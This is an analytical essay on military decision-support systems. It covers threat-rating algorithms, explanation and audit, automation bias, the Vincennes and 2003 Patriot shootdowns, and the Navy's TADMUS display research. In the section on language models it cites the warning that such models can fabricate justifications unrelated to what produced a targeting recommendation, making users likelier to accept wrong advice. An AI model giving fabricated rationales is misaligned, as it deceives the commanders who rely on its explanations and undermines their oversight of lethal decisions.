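# Military decision-support systems that explain their recommendations: audit and the quality of commanders' decisions under time pressure

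## What a commander's decision-support system does

A military decision-support system (DSS) is software that analyses information and offers assessments or recommendations, which a human may accept or reject. Some rank approaching aircraft by how dangerous they look. Others estimate the damage a given bomb would do to houses around a target, or draft plans for moving a brigade. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes all of these from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In his view, a commander who does exactly what the software proposes has still made a decision.

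That is a sound starting point for lawyers, but it explains little about how people behave when they use these systems. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that the word "support" assumes a benefit to the human, when the software often appears to diminish the human's role.

### From a radar echo to an approval

When an aircraft flies towards a US Navy warship, the ship's radar picks up a series of echoes. The combat system joins them into a track, which represents one moving object with a position, altitude, speed and heading. Another receiver may detect the aircraft's own radar. The ship also sends an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, and a friendly or civilian aircraft should reply with a code.

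Engineers call the combining of such sources data fusion, and they usually divide it into levels, which *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (Steinberg, 2006) sets out. Level 0 handles raw signals. Level 1 turns them into objects and classifies each one, for example as an airliner, fighter or helicopter. Level 2 estimates how the objects relate to one another, and level 3 predicts consequences, including threats. The higher levels rely more on inference than on measurement. One of Steinberg's examples is inferring that two entities are cooperating because they are communicating. That inference may often be true, but it could get somebody killed when it is false.

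The next step is ranking. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) describes a rule-based algorithm for this in unusual detail. The algorithm follows the steps that US Navy personnel with air-defence experience at sea were found to use when judging an aircraft. It starts from a template for a type of aircraft, such as an airliner, which holds the values an officer would expect and a baseline threat rating. It then checks six cues in order of weight: where the aircraft came from, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a known air lane, and its radar emissions. A value outside the expected range lowers the fit between aircraft and template by the weight of that cue. If all six values are as expected, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it reads further cues until the fit recovers or the cues run out. Each value also adjusts the threat rating, which is on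 a scale from 1 to 7. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8.

The results go into a list of tracks, most threatening first. In the display that Liebhaber and Feher propose, an officer who selects a track sees a small window with a rating of High, Medium or Low. Officers had told the researchers that a number would make the rating look more precise than it was. An expanded view lists every cue and its raw value, with bars on one side for cues that raised the rating and on the other for cues that lowered it. The officer, rather than the software, then decides whether to call the aircraft by radio, keep watching, or advise the captain to fire. The captain approves or refuses a recommendation to fire.

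Liebhaber and Feher compared the algorithm's ratings with those of 17 experienced people and found a correlation of 0.708, which means the algorithm accounted for about half of the variation in the experts' ratings. Agreement with experts also doesn't guarantee accuracy. When data conflicted with the template they had in mind, the people in these studies kept the template and fitted the data to it, offering an explanation for the conflict in about 36% of such cases. An algorithm built to match them could share this weakness. The researchers also did not study how people choose the template in the first place, although every later step depends on it.

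### Threat assessments, proposed targets and courses of action

The Navy's ranked list is a threat assessment, an estimate of who might do harm. Steinberg, following earlier work, treats a threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent. Sensors can supply decent evidence of capability and opportunity, but intent must always be inferred from behaviour.

Proposing a target means naming an object or person for attack, which implies claims about identity, military value and lawfulness as well as danger. For example, an analyst may nominate a bridge because enemy supplies cross it, even though the bridge threatens nobody. In its comments on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC insists that technical indicators cannot replace human judgement about whether an attack on a person or object would be lawful. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish software that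 processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. Both can contain the same mistake, but software that nominates targets lets people hand over the most serious part of the decision, which is who might live or die.

A course of action (COA) is one of the candidate plans a commander compares for accomplishing a mission. Even a routine COA may involve hundreds of steps, according to the ICRC report. A DSS may either draft COAs or estimate the time and resources each would use and the lives that would be lost. Later events can show whether a threat assessment was true, but a plan can only be judged better or worse by criteria that somebody has chosen.

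Armed forces can link these products together. Holland Michel describes a chain in which one system identifies a threat, another plans the response and a third picks the weapon. If each system passes its output to the next automatically, an error such as a misclassified aircraft can carry through to the finished plan, and the human may be left only to approve or refuse the whole plan.

### Who uses the software, and how long they have

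An operator at an air-defence console may have only seconds to decide, and the setting makes this harder. Liebhaber and Feher describe a typical shipboard combat information centre with more than 20 consoles and up to eight different interface formats. Analysts, who build the case for a target, have more time. A planned attack can take weeks or months to prepare, though they have far less time when a target has just appeared. Staff officers spend hours writing and comparing courses of action. The ICRC report cites a study in which one planning tool cut that work from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

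The commander comes last, receives what everyone else has filtered, and may have less time for each item than the people who prepared it. According to Defense One (2026), in a US air campaign one directorate turns a database of targets into a war plan, and the operations staff turn that plan into orders for flying units. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command as saying that AI tools can turn processes that take hours or even days into seconds. A headquarters can use the saved time to give commanders longer to think, but it can just as well use it on more targets. The ICRC points out that slowing the tempo, which soldiers call tactical patience, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

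### Explanation and audit

An explanation is what a system shows its user about why it made a recommendation, such as evidence, rules, a confidence figure or a written rationale. It helps the user decide at the time, whereas an audit is a later review, for example by an investigator after a strike on the wrong building. A system is auditable if the reviewer can reconstruct what data the system had, what it recommended, what the human saw and what the human did. Much of this depends on provenance, the recorded origin, date and chain of changes of each piece of data behind a recommendation. Without provenance, an investigator may find that a map was wrong but be unable to learn who added the building or when anyone last checked the entry.

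A system can explain its recommendations without keeping a record for audit. The Navy window explains a good deal, and Liebhaber and Feher's guidelines require the cues on the screen to be the same ones the algorithm uses to compute the threat rating. The explanation is therefore faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the recommendation and not just a plausible reason for it. But none of the seven guidelines provides for saving the window's contents for a later reviewer. The window's history of the threat rating is for the officer on watch. In the combat centres that Liebhaber and Feher describe, crews wrote critical data on a whiteboard or a notepad, and anything on the whiteboard was lost once someone wiped it. An airliner's flight recorder, by contrast, keeps a detailed record for investigators but gives the pilot no information during the flight.

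### Accepting and rejecting advice

Explanations are supposed to help people tell right advice from wrong. Researchers study this by sorting cases according to whether the advice was right and whether the person accepted it.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, which may come from algorithm aversion |
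| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: a commission error, which may come from automation bias | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) ties it to the skill of telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes people with this bias as monitoring both the system and the task less than the system's accuracy or the task's importance would justify. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice despite having good reason to accept it, for instance because the user feels confident of managing without it.

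A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert. Omission errors fit the table only if the absence of an alert counts as advice. An operator who stops looking because there is no warning has treated its absence as advice that nothing is coming.

General suspicion does not cure automation bias. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100, and rejecting its advice always reverses the result. An operator who accepts every recommendation makes five commission errors. One who rejects ten at random will, on average, correct 0.5 errors and reverse 9.5 right answers, which lowers the number of correct results from 95 to 86. Rejection helps only when the operator has some way to identify the bad recommendations, which an explanation ought to provide.

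The table also leaves out what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore starts from the person's initial decision and looks at whether it changes after the advice. An officer who had already concluded "hostile" and then reads "hostile" on the screen has agreed with the system but may not have relied on it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) adds a row to the table for advice that is about as good as the answer the person would have reached alone. Much of the advice commanders receive probably belongs in that row, because it often concerns a choice among several defensible plans.

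### Good decisions that end badly

Decision quality is how good a decision was given what the decision-maker could know at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Suppose reconnaissance puts the chance that the northern road is clear at 80%, and the southern road at 50%. Taking the northern road is a good decision even if it leads to an ambush, and ignoring the reports to take the southern road is a bad one even if the commander arrives unharmed. Over ten such trips, a commander who took the northern road would expect two ambushes and one who took the southern road would expect five, but an inquiry usually has only one trip to examine.

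Better software can narrow this gap between decision and outcome but not close it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, and counts "What will the enemy do?" among the questions nobody can answer with certainty. Holland Michel notes that a DSS can work exactly as designed and still contribute to a harmful decision, for example when a commander bases an attack solely on the system's incomplete picture.

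Two competent commanders may also look at the same screen and choose differently. They may give different odds to the same ambiguous report, or agree on the odds but weigh the stakes differently. For example, one might accept a longer approach march to spare a village the fighting, while the other judges that too many people in the unit waiting for relief would die because of the delay. Even in the narrower job of rating aircraft, experienced Navy personnel typically used between 6 and 13 of the 18 cues that the researchers identified. Their ratings differed enough that Liebhaber and Feher counted it in the algorithm's favour that its ratings fell within the experts' range. Someone therefore has to specify whose priorities determine whether a plan is right before it can be entered in the "right" row of the reliance table.

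### From written rules to language models

Wood and colleagues trace decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when developers built them on intricate decision trees and gradually added expert knowledge. The Navy algorithm is a later rule-based system. The same input always gives the same output, a reviewer can read the rules, and the software can display which value changed the rating and by how much. The weakness of rule-based systems is that somebody has to write a rule for every circumstance that matters. The ICRC report notes that those of the 1980s became impossible to maintain when they had too many rules.

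Machine learning replaces the written rules with training. Developers supply many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The system classifies an object as a missile because it resembles examples labelled "missile" in the training data, but no line of code defines that resemblance. The system can show its user a confidence score. Other methods can highlight the parts of an image that seem to have mattered most, but these highlights are estimates of what influenced the model's output. The confidence score may be unreliable when the battlefield looks unlike the training data, which is where CSET expects such systems to fail.

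Holland Michel adds that learned systems may give different outputs for the same input. That is true of some designs, but a trained model with fixed settings can be perfectly repeatable. Even then, an investigator may rerun the model, get the same wrong answer and still not know why the model produced it.

Large language models, which generate text, are the newest addition to these systems. Suppliers advertise them for briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, the AI platform at the centre of US military operations, now includes them. A language model can generate a fluent answer to "why this target?", but nothing guarantees that the reasons in that answer are the ones that produced the recommendation. CSET warns that these models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.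 A reader can check whether the intelligence report that the text cites exists, whether it supports the claim, and how old it is.

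## Two air-defence failures: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air-defence crews relied on decision-support software long before military headquarters used language models. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people on board, and investigators have since reconstructed the event almost second by second. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Vincennes had correct data about the airliner, but its crew believed otherwise. The Patriot software reported missiles where there were none, and the operators had little reason or little time to doubt it.

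### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missiles' impact. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz the whole time. One of its guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre. The airliner was 27 minutes late and came from Bandar Abbas, an airfield Iran also used for F-14 fighters. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. A standing order required US ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so an operator gave the airliner that label.

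Aircraft can answer an IFF challenge in several modes. Mode II is military, while airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 transmitted Mode III code 6760 for the whole flight. Aegis, the ship's combat system, recorded that code along with the aircraft's position and altitude, but the crew's accounts increasingly differed from the recording.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
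|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 ft, Mode III 6760 | The identification supervisor recalls reading the code as 6675 |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft, Mode III 6760 only | The supervisor announces a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The captain's air-defence adviser tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching; another officer says it may be a commercial aircraft |
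| 0652 | 22 miles, 9,200 ft, climbing | One operator recalls the altitude starting to fall between 25 and 20 miles |
| 0653 | 15 miles, 11,000 ft | An air controller recalls 7,700 ft |
| 0654 | 12 miles, 12,370 ft, 380 knots | The supervisor recalls 7,800 ft, descending, at 445 knots |

The captain turned the firing key five seconds after 0654. The missiles hit 38 seconds later, when the airliner was 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet and still climbing inside its assigned air corridor.

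The F-14 label came from a reading on a separate IFF device at the supervisor's console. The device picked up replies from one chosen distance, called a range gate. The supervisor had set the gate on Bandar Abbas and had to move it by hand to follow the aircraft after take-off. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* presents this explanation as fact. The investigators called it plausible but said they could not verify where the reply came from.

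Aegis never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner's track. But the supervisor reported code 1100, which the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used, and he told everyone on the internal voice circuit. The tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but nobody changed their mind. A sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes this to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

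The altitude error is harder to explain. The four large screens in front of the senior officers could not display altitude as it changed, but a small read-out on each console could. The coordinator, convinced that he was tracking a fighter, used every gap on the circuit to report it closing and descending. The captain's adviser passed this on without looking at the read-out in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Meanwhile, other crew members were radioing warnings to the aircraft that gave its correct altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. They sent some of those warnings on a military frequency, addressed to an Iranian fighter.

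The two senior officers who endorsed the report disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would have had to treat as hostile any unidentified aircraft that kept closing and ignored warnings, even without the F-14 label. He doubted that the altitude report was decisive. General George Crist of US Central Command thought it may have been pivotal. The captain's conduct fits Crist's view somewhat better. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar, so he was still weighing evidence then, though by 10 miles he had almost no time left to do so.

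Both men approved of the captain's decision given what he had been told. That is a fair way to judge the captain, but better information was available on the ship. A judgement about decision quality therefore depends on whether "what could be known at the time" means what the commander was told or what was on a console a few feet away from him.

### What the tapes showed and what they missed

Crowe first said publicly that the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving, and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation contradicted him on all three points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The ship's own report after the engagement had also described a descent. Without a recording, investigators would have had several witnesses who remembered the aircraft descending, and the official account might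 well have been that it was a diving F-14.

Analysts at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, extracted the aircraft's movements, its IFF replies and many of the operators' button presses from the Aegis tapes. The investigators combined these data with testimony, logs and recorded radio traffic in a single timeline, and underlined the events that came from the tapes. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the missiles, because the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons. That officer was inexperienced, and Crist concluded that putting him in the post had deprived the captain of a double check on the reports.

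When the investigators found that the tapes did not match the testimony, they brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is certain of the story rejects data that don't fit it. This is a reasonable explanation of the coordinator's behaviour, but it does not show where the wrong numbers came from.

The tapes contain two hints about why the crew's memories differed from the data. Aegis did record the airliner at 7,800 feet, the altitude that two of the crew remembered, but only after the missiles had hit it, so they may have remembered a real reading but placed it too early. The crew may also have confused two aircraft because of a reused track number. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides had given it. A British warship soon reported a friendly strike aircraft,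 more than 100 miles away, as 4474. An operator on the Vincennes called up the old number for five seconds, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and two of his shipmates later remembered the airliner at 445 and 450 knots. This could be a coincidence, and the investigators never satisfactorily reconciled the reports of a descent with the data.

They could not settle it because the ship's recordings did not cover what the senior officers did or heard. Nobody could extract data from the part of Aegis that ran those officers' displays, so the console actions of the captain, his adviser and the tactical action officer are unknown. The ship taped its external radio circuits, but the US Department of Defense report's list of recorded circuits does not include the internal ones on which the crew reported the altitude, so the evidence of what the captain heard in the last minute before the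 ship fired comes from memory.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

*What is Human in Judgment?* cites the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official report does not support this account. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to make that judgement.

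Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude, and tied Mode III code 6760 to the track. All of this fitted an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes. Operators assigned the track's labels. One entered "unknown assumed enemy" under the standing order, and another tagged it as an F-14. Aegis could automatically label a track "assumed enemy", but only at speeds between 1,150 and 2,200 knots, at least three times the airliner's speed.

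The crew ignored accurate measurements, but Aegis had given them no identification to reject. If it had displayed "airliner" and the crew had overruled it, the remedy might have been more trust in automation. Instead, the crew first trusted a reading from another device too much, and then trusted one another too much.

### Patriot and the missiles that were not there

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and far more cluttered airspace. Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, and his early studies found that its automatic logic handled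 ambiguous cases too unreliably for use against aircraft. The Army at first told units not to use that mode. It reversed that guidance after the 1991 Gulf War, because shooting down a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a human to direct every step.

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, while a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry's finding that the criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew's screen showed the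 symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired.

The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 challenges but lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in any mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

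The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous against a real missile, and the crew had no good way to tell the difference. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

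After this, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they told batteries to leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. In April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile destroyed an F/A-18 that Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

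An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. The board may have been right that there was evidence to abort, but that evidence is much easier to pick out afterwards than while the missile is in the air.

### How rare mistakes became likely

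The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, explains why Patriot could work well against missiles and still endanger friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the panel judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. Training crews to trust the system made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

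The records of the Tornado's loss were weaker than those for the Vincennes. The RAF board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, statements from British and American witnesses, and information from the US Army's parallel investigations. These were enough for the board to establish which codes the battery lacked and why the flight path had met the criteria. But the published summary has no timeline of console actions comparable to the one for the Vincennes. The Defense Science Board wrote of the Patriot incidents in general that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes".

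The panel wanted the military to repair Mode 4, which had also performed poorly in exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It wanted air-defence systems to share tracks properly, since a battery could be "very much alone". For Patriot, it recommended more operator control over major actions, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. The British commander who reviewed the RAF board's work called for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. In its public summary, the panel complained about missing data but did not recommend better recording of what operators see and do.

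### Would a human in the loop have prevented them?

Humans controlled every important step on the Vincennes. The captain turned the key himself after asking his headquarters, which agreed but had no time to verify what he told it. One officer told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Involving more people did not add checks, because each relied on the person before. The coordinator treated one supervisor's reading as certain, the adviser based advice on it, and it then reached headquarters, so another approver would have received the same report of an F-14.

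People on another ship judged the same aircraft more accurately. On the Sides, 18 miles away, two operators judged it to be a commercial flight carrying pilgrims, and the captain judged it no threat. However, their task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for their ship, and the captain based his judgement partly on how far away it would pass.

By the RAF board's account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had a decision to make, and their case shows that a veto is of little use without independent evidence. They saw a missile symbol, sent an IFF challenge, and took the lack of a reply as confirmation. But the lack of an IFF reply was already one of the criteria behind the classification, so they were counting the same evidence twice. A display that listed the criteria could have shown them this. It would not have told them that the aircraft was a Tornado, and a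 link to headquarters would probably have helped more.

The F/A-18 shootdown is the best case for keeping a human in the loop. In semi-automatic mode, bringing the launchers to ready would not have fired anything until an operator authorised the shot. That might have saved the pilot if the false track had disappeared or somebody had questioned it. But the operator might also have approved the shot within a few seconds, because the track looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The standby procedure was also meant to put a human back in control, and it failed because the officer did not know, or did not remember, what his order would make the system do.

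After the Vincennes incident, Crowe mainly proposed better displays. He wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he wanted commanders to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest. The captain had kept his own display on the gunboats and was relying on what people told him about the aircraft, so a word such as "ascending" on a shared screen would at least have given someone a reason to contradict those reports. The Navy later funded TADMUS, a research programme on how to support officers making decisions like the captain's.

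## The US Navy's TADMUS decision aid

The US Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme in response to the Vincennes shootdown and an earlier attack on USS Stark. The Stark's captain had judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held his fire, and 37 of his crew died. An aid that only made officers more reluctant to shoot might have helped on the Vincennes, but it would not have helped on the Stark.

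The researchers worked on training and displays. Their prototype DSS was for the captain, who needs the overall picture, and the tactical action officer, who manages the many tracks in more detail. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe the goal in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* as presenting data the ship already had in a form that suited the decision. They wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

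### How experienced officers decide

In textbook decision analysis, a person lists every option, chooses and weights criteria, scores each option and picks the one with the highest total. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, argue that an officer with a few minutes to identify an aircraft cannot work this way. TADMUS therefore drew on two other accounts of decision-making.

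The first is recognition-primed decision making, a model Klein (1993) put forward in *Decision Making in Action*. An experienced person matches the situation to a familiar pattern, which reminds them what to expect, which cues to watch and what worked last time. If the response is obvious, they act. Otherwise, they imagine carrying it out, then either fix any flaw they notice or move on to the next most typical response.

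Explanation-based reasoning comes from research on jurors by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. Jurors arranged the evidence into a story, then chose the verdict that matched it. An officer may do the same when data seem to conflict, for example when an aircraft with its radar off dives towards the ship. The officer's story has to account for both the dive and the radar being off, and an attack calls for a different response from a radar failure.

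Hutchins and colleagues cite an analysis of 14 real incidents, covering 183 decisions by senior officers in Aegis combat centres. Of these, 103 were judgements about what was happening, and the analysts classed about 87% as recognition and the rest as story-building. The other 80 were about what to do, and the officers compared several options in only 5% of them. These figures show how officers usually decide but don't measure the quality of their decisions. The Vincennes crew also recognised a familiar pattern, but it was the wrong one. In another chapter of Klein's collection, Marvin Cohen argues that aids should support better versions of the strategies people already prefer, which is roughly what the TADMUS designers attempted.

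To find out where officers needed help, the researchers first watched six pairs work through four simulated scenarios with the Navy's existing displays. Each scenario lasted about 25 minutes and had 11 to 14 important contacts among many others. On average, the officers took only half of the actions that the rules of engagement required and made 14 errors serious enough to risk lives or major political embarrassment. In such tests, officers mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first judgement of a track regardless of what they learned later.

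### What each part of the display was for

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe six modules, which shared one screen.

| Module | What it showed | How it was meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| Track Summary | Current speed, altitude, course and range, and the system's threat assessment | Officers could read basic data without asking a colleague |
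| Track Profile | The aircraft's past path, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Officers could recognise a flight pattern at a glance |
| Response Manager | Planned actions, with the earliest and latest useful time for each | Officers could recall the response that goes with the pattern |
| Comparison to Norms | Coloured squares marking each value as a fit, a misfit or unknown | Officers could match the aircraft to a typical threat or non-threat |
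| Basis for Assessment | Evidence for and against a hypothesis, and the assumptions it needs | Officers could build and test a story |
| Track Priority List and Alerts | The most urgent tracks and the next action for each | Officers would not fixate on one aircraft |

Most of these are what human-factors researchers call status displays, which show the situation and leave the conclusion to the user. A command display would read "engage", and the officer would have to infer the reasons. Hutchins and colleagues cite experiments in which people understood a system's state more accurately with status displays. Officers who reviewed early versions had also asked to see the raw data before any decision to fire. The Response Manager combines the two types, prompting an action such as jamming and also showing that the aircraft has come within the range where jamming works.

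A revised version put an arrow beside each aircraft's altitude to show whether it was climbing or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had recommended after the Vincennes.

The designers intended Basis for Assessment to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. Navy air-defence personnel had shown this bias in an earlier study. Some evidence also suggested that a display could reduce it, since Army intelligence analysts were less prone to it when their displays explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions.

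### One aircraft, two stories

The following track is invented, but it follows the module's format and uses cues that the TADMUS reports discuss. An aircraft has taken off from a hostile coast and is heading towards the ship. In the last minute it has descended from 14,000 feet to 10,000, and it is slowing down. The pilot has not answered a radio warning. The ship has detected no radar emissions from the aircraft.

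Its altitude does not settle much. Officers generally consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet harmless and one below 10,000 feet more of a threat, and many aircraft of both kinds fly in between. On the older consoles, the captain would have to remember the earlier altitude and subtract to notice the descent. The Track Profile draws it as a line, and also shows whether the aircraft is close enough to fire. To the captain it looks like an attack, so he opens Basis for Assessment and compares "threat" with "non-threat". (The module also offers "unknown".)

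| | Threat | Non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Supporting evidence** | It is descending, slowing and heading for the ship, and the pilot has not answered | It is emitting no radar signals |
| **Counter-evidence** | It is emitting no radar signals | It is descending, slowing and heading for the ship, and the pilot has not answered |
| **Assumptions** | It carries a weapon, and the pilot is keeping the radar off to avoid detection | The pilot cannot hear the warning, and is descending to land beyond the ship |

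The row of assumptions is probably the most useful, because the captain can check them. Morrison and colleagues give the example of sending a friendly aircraft to see whether the suspect is carrying a weapon. The captain might also try another radio frequency. The Response Manager shows how long he can wait before it is too late to take a defensive action.

The lists do not show the officer how much each item should count. Four items favour "threat" and one favours "non-threat", but an aircraft coming in to land would also descend and slow down, so those two items are weaker evidence than they seem. The underlying model assigns each piece of data to one conclusion, so its rules had to place "slowing" under one even though it fits both. An officer who has already made up his mind could also use the assumptions to explain away evidence against his view. Liebhaber and Feher's participants explained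 away conflicting data even without a display to help them.

### The test with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the first prototype with eight teams of experienced officers in a simulated combat information centre. Each team played four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the existing displays alone and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. In each scenario, many contacts appeared in a short time, and a good number of them were highly ambiguous.

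At set points, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the aid, teams named more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft were obvious by then. Teams with the aid were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. Both gains were significant at the 5% level, meaning that if the aid had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in 20. Morrison and colleagues do not give a margin of error for either gain.

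The results on communication are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports significantly fewer messages to clarify the tactical situation, but in the detailed results the significant drop is in messages passing on sensor data, and the overall amount of clarification did not differ. Officers did ask for fewer clarifications about matters the display covered, such as speed and altitude. The sensor-data result is probably less certain than it looks, because its statistical test implies 16 paired observations from only eight teams. The abstract also attributes greater confidence and lower workload to the aid, but the results section gives no score for either.

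The officers rated the prototype's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They thought Basis for Assessment would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, especially when data conflicted and they had time to read the explanation. Such attacks had prompted much of this work, but Morrison and colleagues report no comparison of mistaken attacks with and without the aid. They also do not report what officers did when the aid's threat assessment was wrong, so the study cannot show whether the explanation protected officers from automation bias.

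The researchers could not separate the effects of the six modules either. Observers saw officers mostly using the upper half of the screen, which held the summary, the profile and the Response Manager. The gains may therefore have come more from clear graphics and reminders than from the lists of evidence. Morrison, Marshall and colleagues (1997), in *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments*, explain that removing one module at a time would not have isolated its effect, because the modules overlap and work together, and experts are good at compensating for a poor display. The team tracked officers' eyes instead. In preliminary data, seven officers differed widely in how they scanned the screen, and these differences grew when the scenario became more demanding.

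### Scoring a response that experts dispute

Hutchins and colleagues accept that in extreme cases such a decision has no clear right or wrong answer, so they scored teams against the rules of engagement. Experts judged whether each team had warned threatening aircraft, illuminated them with radar and taken defensive action at the specified times.

This score measures whether officers followed procedure, which is not quite the same as decision quality. In the earlier baseline tests, raters counted two firings on F-1 Mirage fighters as errors because the officers had skipped steps such as identifying or warning the aircraft, not necessarily because firing was wrong. Scoring procedure does have the advantage that officers get no credit for careless decisions that happen to turn out well.

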